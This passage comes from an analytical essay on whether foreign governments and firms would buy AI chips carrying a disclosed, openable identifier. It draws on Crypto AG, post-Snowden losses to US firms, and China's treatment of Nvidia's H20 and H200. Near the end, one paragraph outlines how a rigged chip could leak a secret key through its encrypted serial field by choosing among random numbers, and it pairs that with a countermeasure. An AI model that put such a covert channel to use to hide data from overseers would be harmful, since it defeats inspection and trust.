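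Crypto's annual sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its Crypto machines had let the British read its messages during the Falklands War. Crypto sent its scientific adviser, a Swedish mathematician who secretly worked with the CIA, to say that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that the main product was unbreakable, and Argentina kept buying the machines.

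In 1992, Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who knew nothing about its owners. After nine months in custody, he returned to Switzerland and began telling journalists about his suspicions. At least six countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts. Iran started buying again almost at once, although it had the most reason to worry.

By the middle of the decade Crypto AG was surviving on American money, but many governments kept their old machines because they never got around to replacing them. The company had also bribed officials and spread rumours about its rivals, so its sales reflect more than trust. Still, they suggest that even customers with serious suspicions will stay with a supplier for years if nobody can prove those suspicions and changing systems is a nuisance.

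Learning about the access put buyers off, whether they heard about it from the manufacturer beforehand or from a newspaper afterwards. Disclosing the access was not always enough to deter them, since Lotus had done so for Notes and still sold the program to the Swedish parliament. Crypto AG's sales figures are a poor guide for AI chips. Its machines worked for spying because the customers didn't know about the access, whereas a system for tracing AI chips depends on a public law and a register of buyers and could not stay secret for long.

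### The cost to Crypto AG's successor

In 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, bought the Crypto AG brand and part of the business, which he renamed Crypto International. The company sold new equipment, and its owners insist they had nothing to do with the CIA. By the end of 2020 it had dismissed most of its staff, which looks like a clear case of a scandal ruining an honest supplier.

But the company apparently did not fail for lack of customers. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court's *Crypto Affair* (2020) records that the Swiss government suspended its general export licence in December 2019, two months before the *Post* published its story. According to Swissinfo's *Crypto International blames Swiss government for imminent demise*, the owners said that foreign governments, including some in the European Union, were still placing orders that the company could not legally deliver.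 The owners had an obvious interest in blaming the government, but Sweden's behaviour supports their account. Schneier's *Swiss-Swedish Diplomatic Row Over Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that Sweden called off a meeting between the two countries' foreign ministers in October 2020 because the ban was keeping equipment from Swedish agencies. According to Swissinfo, a Swiss parliamentary report later criticised the decision to revoke the licence.

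### What American companies lost after 2013

The best evidence about honest suppliers comes from the aftermath of Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. One of the programmes he revealed, PRISM, collected data from large American internet companies. ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, soon forecast that American cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion by 2016. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss to the wider industry at up to $180 billion.

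Forrester, a market research firm, later surveyed 1,668 business technology managers outside the United States, according to SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015). Data Center Knowledge's *Impact of NSA Surveillance on US Cloud Providers* reports that 26 per cent of their companies had stopped or reduced their spending on internet services from American firms. About a third of those, or roughly 9 per cent of the companies surveyed, gave surveillance as a reason.

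Forrester used this survey to calculate a new total of $47 billion over three years. It says most of this fell on traditional outsourcing companies and only a little over $500 million on cloud services. If Forrester's later figure is right, ITIF's forecast for the cloud was about 40 to 70 times too high. ITIF nonetheless told Fortune (2015) that losses would far exceed $35 billion, but gave no new total.

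| Source | Figure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| ITIF, 2013 | $22–35 billion by 2016, cloud only | Forecast |
| Forrester, 2013 | Up to $180 billion by 2016 | Forecast |
| Forrester, after its survey | $47 billion over three years | Estimate based on a survey |
| TahawulTech, on Cisco, autumn 2013 | Orders down 18% in China, 25% in Brazil, 30% in Russia | Orders the company recorded |

Only the last row records actual business. Cisco makes the equipment that directs traffic on computer networks, which a spy agency would want to control. TahawulTech's *Cisco issues grim forecast after falling short in emerging markets* reports that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, thought surveillance had affected sales in China but was not the main problem across developing countries. Orders fell by 18 per cent in China, Mexico and India alike, and Cisco was also replacing some of its products. BIIA's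 *Cisco results buffeted by macroeconomic conditions* reports that the finance chief told Reuters he could not easily separate politics from the economy.

The losses in China did last. Telecom Ramblings' *Cisco Under Siege* (2014) reports that Cisco's revenue there was down 23 per cent the following summer. Fortune's *China drops Apple, Cisco & Intel for state purchases* (2015) describes a Reuters analysis of the list of products that China's central ministries could buy. Cisco had 60 products on the list in 2012 and none by late 2014. The number of foreign brands on the list fell by a third, but more than half of those with security products disappeared.

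That difference suggests security mattered to Beijing. But the list grew by over 2,000 products in two years, nearly all of them Chinese, and an executive at a Western technology company called the security concerns a pretext for building up local industry. Beijing probably had both motives, and both were reasons to favor Chinese suppliers.

Brazil, which had less of an industry to protect, chose Saab over Boeing in December 2013 for a $4.5 billion order of fighter jets. Time's *Brazil Snubs U.S.-Based Boeing In Retaliation For NSA Spying* reports that an anonymous official told Reuters "the NSA problem ruined it for the Americans". But Deccan Herald's *How US spying cost Boeing* reports that Saab also offered the best combination of price, maintenance costs and technology for Brazilian companies. Spying seems to hurt a supplier most when a competitor's offer is already about as good.

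In Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact*, more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed said the leak had led them to use more encryption. Encryption let them keep their American supplier while stopping it from reading their data. The only comparable remedy a chip's owner has against a built-in identifier is to keep the chip from replying.

### The H20 and Chinese purchases

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, the processor Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the accusation that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. The regulator did not name the experts or publish any tests. Nvidia denied the charge, and no public evidence has supported it.

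The timing suggests that the suspicion came from Congress's public discussion of tracking chips. Members had introduced the Chip Security Act in May, and the discussion let Beijing make a plausible accusation before any such law had passed.

Sales of the H20 then collapsed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the American government blocked further exports. The government relented in July, but Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. Its finance chief said large orders never came because of geopolitical problems and growing competition in China.

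Some of Beijing's actions that year are consistent with a fear of spying. Bloomberg reported in August that officials had discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for work related to the government or national security. Another possible explanation is that Beijing was offended. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese leaders took exception to remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had said on television that the aim was to sell China inferior chips and get its developers addicted to American technology.

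Other decisions are easier to explain as industrial policy. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, after officials concluded that Chinese processors were as good as the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China. In November Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips. That rule also excluded AMD and Intel, which the regulator had not accused of anything.

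The H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, provided a better test. President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China. If Beijing's main worry had been a hidden off-switch, the H200 should have been at least as alarming. Chinese customs officers turned it away at first, but in late January 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the import of several hundred thousand, mostly for three large internet companies. A month later Nvidia still had no revenue from these sales and didn't know whether China would let the chips in.

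This hesitation suggests that Chinese officials were weighing their companies' need for good chips against their own wish to give Huawei and other local manufacturers a market. Security probably mattered for government computers, and elsewhere it was a useful argument for buying local chips. Chinese companies themselves seem less worried, since they have paid smugglers tens of thousands of dollars per chip, although a careful buyer could also protect itself by keeping the chips offline.

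China is therefore a poor guide to how other countries would treat an openable identity. It would have good reasons to reject one, since the system's first purpose would be to find chips that had reached China illegally. China would also probably keep replacing American chips even if they had no identifier.

### Buyers in the Gulf, Asia and Europe

Gulf states have accepted considerable American supervision to get the chips they want. In 2024 the Emirati company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems as it secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 processors if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Because these companies were already agreeing to tell Washington where the chips were, an identifier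 that only an authority could open would add less supervision than it would in an ordinary sale.

Malaysia has also cooperated. Since July 2025 it has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or move them through the country. This suggests its government will tolerate tracing, at least when its own officials do the checking. India's main interest has been supply. In a joint statement in February 2026, India and the United States promised more trade in processors for data centres.

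The European Commission made a similar point in January 2025, when it objected to the Biden administration's proposed limits on how many advanced chips some member states could buy. It said that Europe should be able to buy American chips freely. But Europeans have since become more nervous about depending on American suppliers. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but the court decided later that year to move to German software.

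All these governments were responding to export limits, reporting duties or the threat of losing a service. Their behaviour helps show what buyers will tolerate, but none of them was choosing between a chip whose identity another government could unlock and an equally good chip without that feature. The court's example suggests that European buyers would care more about whether Washington could switch a chip off than about whether it could learn the chip's serial number.

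### How good the alternatives are

An identifier affects sales much less if the buyer has no other supplier. Huawei is the most important alternative. In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with one of Nvidia's best systems, the GB200 NVL72. Huawei's system had about 1.7 times the computing power, but it needed more than five times as many chips and about four times as much electricity. The extra electricity use is a much smaller drawback in the Gulf than in countries where power is expensive.

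Supply limited foreign buyers' use of Chinese chips more than performance did. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. In May, the US government had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world might violate American export controls. A buyer in Malaysia who wanted to avoid an American identifier therefore had to find enough Chinese chips and accept the legal risk of using them.

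These obstacles may not last. Ansari warns that the period in which a few companies control chip manufacturing, and so can build in such controls, is getting shorter. He cites an estimate that meters that measure a chip's computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If that work had started when his paper appeared in April 2026, the meters would become common between late 2031 and spring 2034. An openable identity should be quicker because it could build on existing attestation, but it would still have to reach the market before buyers had a good substitute.

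Foreign buyers would have reason to distrust Chinese chips too. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and the United States has long kept Huawei out of its networks for that reason. Many buyers would be choosing between an American chip with a disclosed identifier and a Chinese chip with no known one.

### Whether disclosure would help

Supporters of a disclosed chip identity can argue that foreign buyers are already suspicious. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, quoted by Hoffman and colleagues, found that customers could not tell how strong an encryption product was, so they sometimes chose a foreign one because the American one looked weaker. The accusation against the H20 did not depend on any demonstrated feature. If a manufacturer published exactly what its chips reveal, to whom and under what rules, buyers would at least have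 specific claims to check.

Foreign buyers could check the disclosed feature, but they could not confirm that it was the only one unless independent laboratories also compared finished chips with the published design.

A rigged chip could also leak secrets through the sealed field. The chip is supposed to use a fresh random number each time it encrypts its serial number, so the result should look like noise. But it could try about a thousand random numbers and send the result in which ten particular bits carried part of a hidden message. Outsiders would see nothing odd, and the proof attached to the field would still be valid. At ten bits per reply, the chip could leak a 256-bit secret key in 26 replies. Designers could prevent this by having the owner's computer choose part of the random number and making the chip prove that it used that part, much as Leighton's repair stopped users from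 hiding a message in their keys. A buyer who understood the problem would want to see that protection in the design.

Rivals would advertise against the identifier whatever safeguards it had, as European companies did against American encryption in the 1990s. Disclosing the identifier would give them accurate material for those advertisements, but it would also give the manufacturer an answer. Lotus had no such answer in Sweden because its customers learned about the key from a newspaper.

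A disclosed identity would probably cost American companies some sales at first, mostly to governments and armed forces. Buyers could come to trust it later if their own experts could test it, their government helped decide when to open an identity, and the chip had no off-switch. Without any of these conditions, disclosure would mainly confirm buyers' fears.

Orders from Nvidia's customers may soon provide better evidence, because foreign AI cloud companies now have to use Fleet Intelligence to show where their chips are. If those companies keep ordering at the same rate as exempt foreign customers, that would suggest buyers accept having their chips located when they are told about it and the chips are good enough. The comparison would need to allow for shortages, since a company that has waited a year for chips may accept almost any condition.

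A more direct test would be to offer buyers the same chip with and without an openable identity and see how large a discount they wanted for the version with one. The result would be most informative in a market where Huawei could deliver a comparable system on time. If a Gulf or Indian buyer with that choice accepted the identifiable chip for a discount of 2 or 3 per cent, fear of foreign identification would be a minor commercial problem. If the buyer wanted 30 per cent off, or if defence ministries refused the chip at any price, American companies would have good reason to expect the feature to help their competitors.
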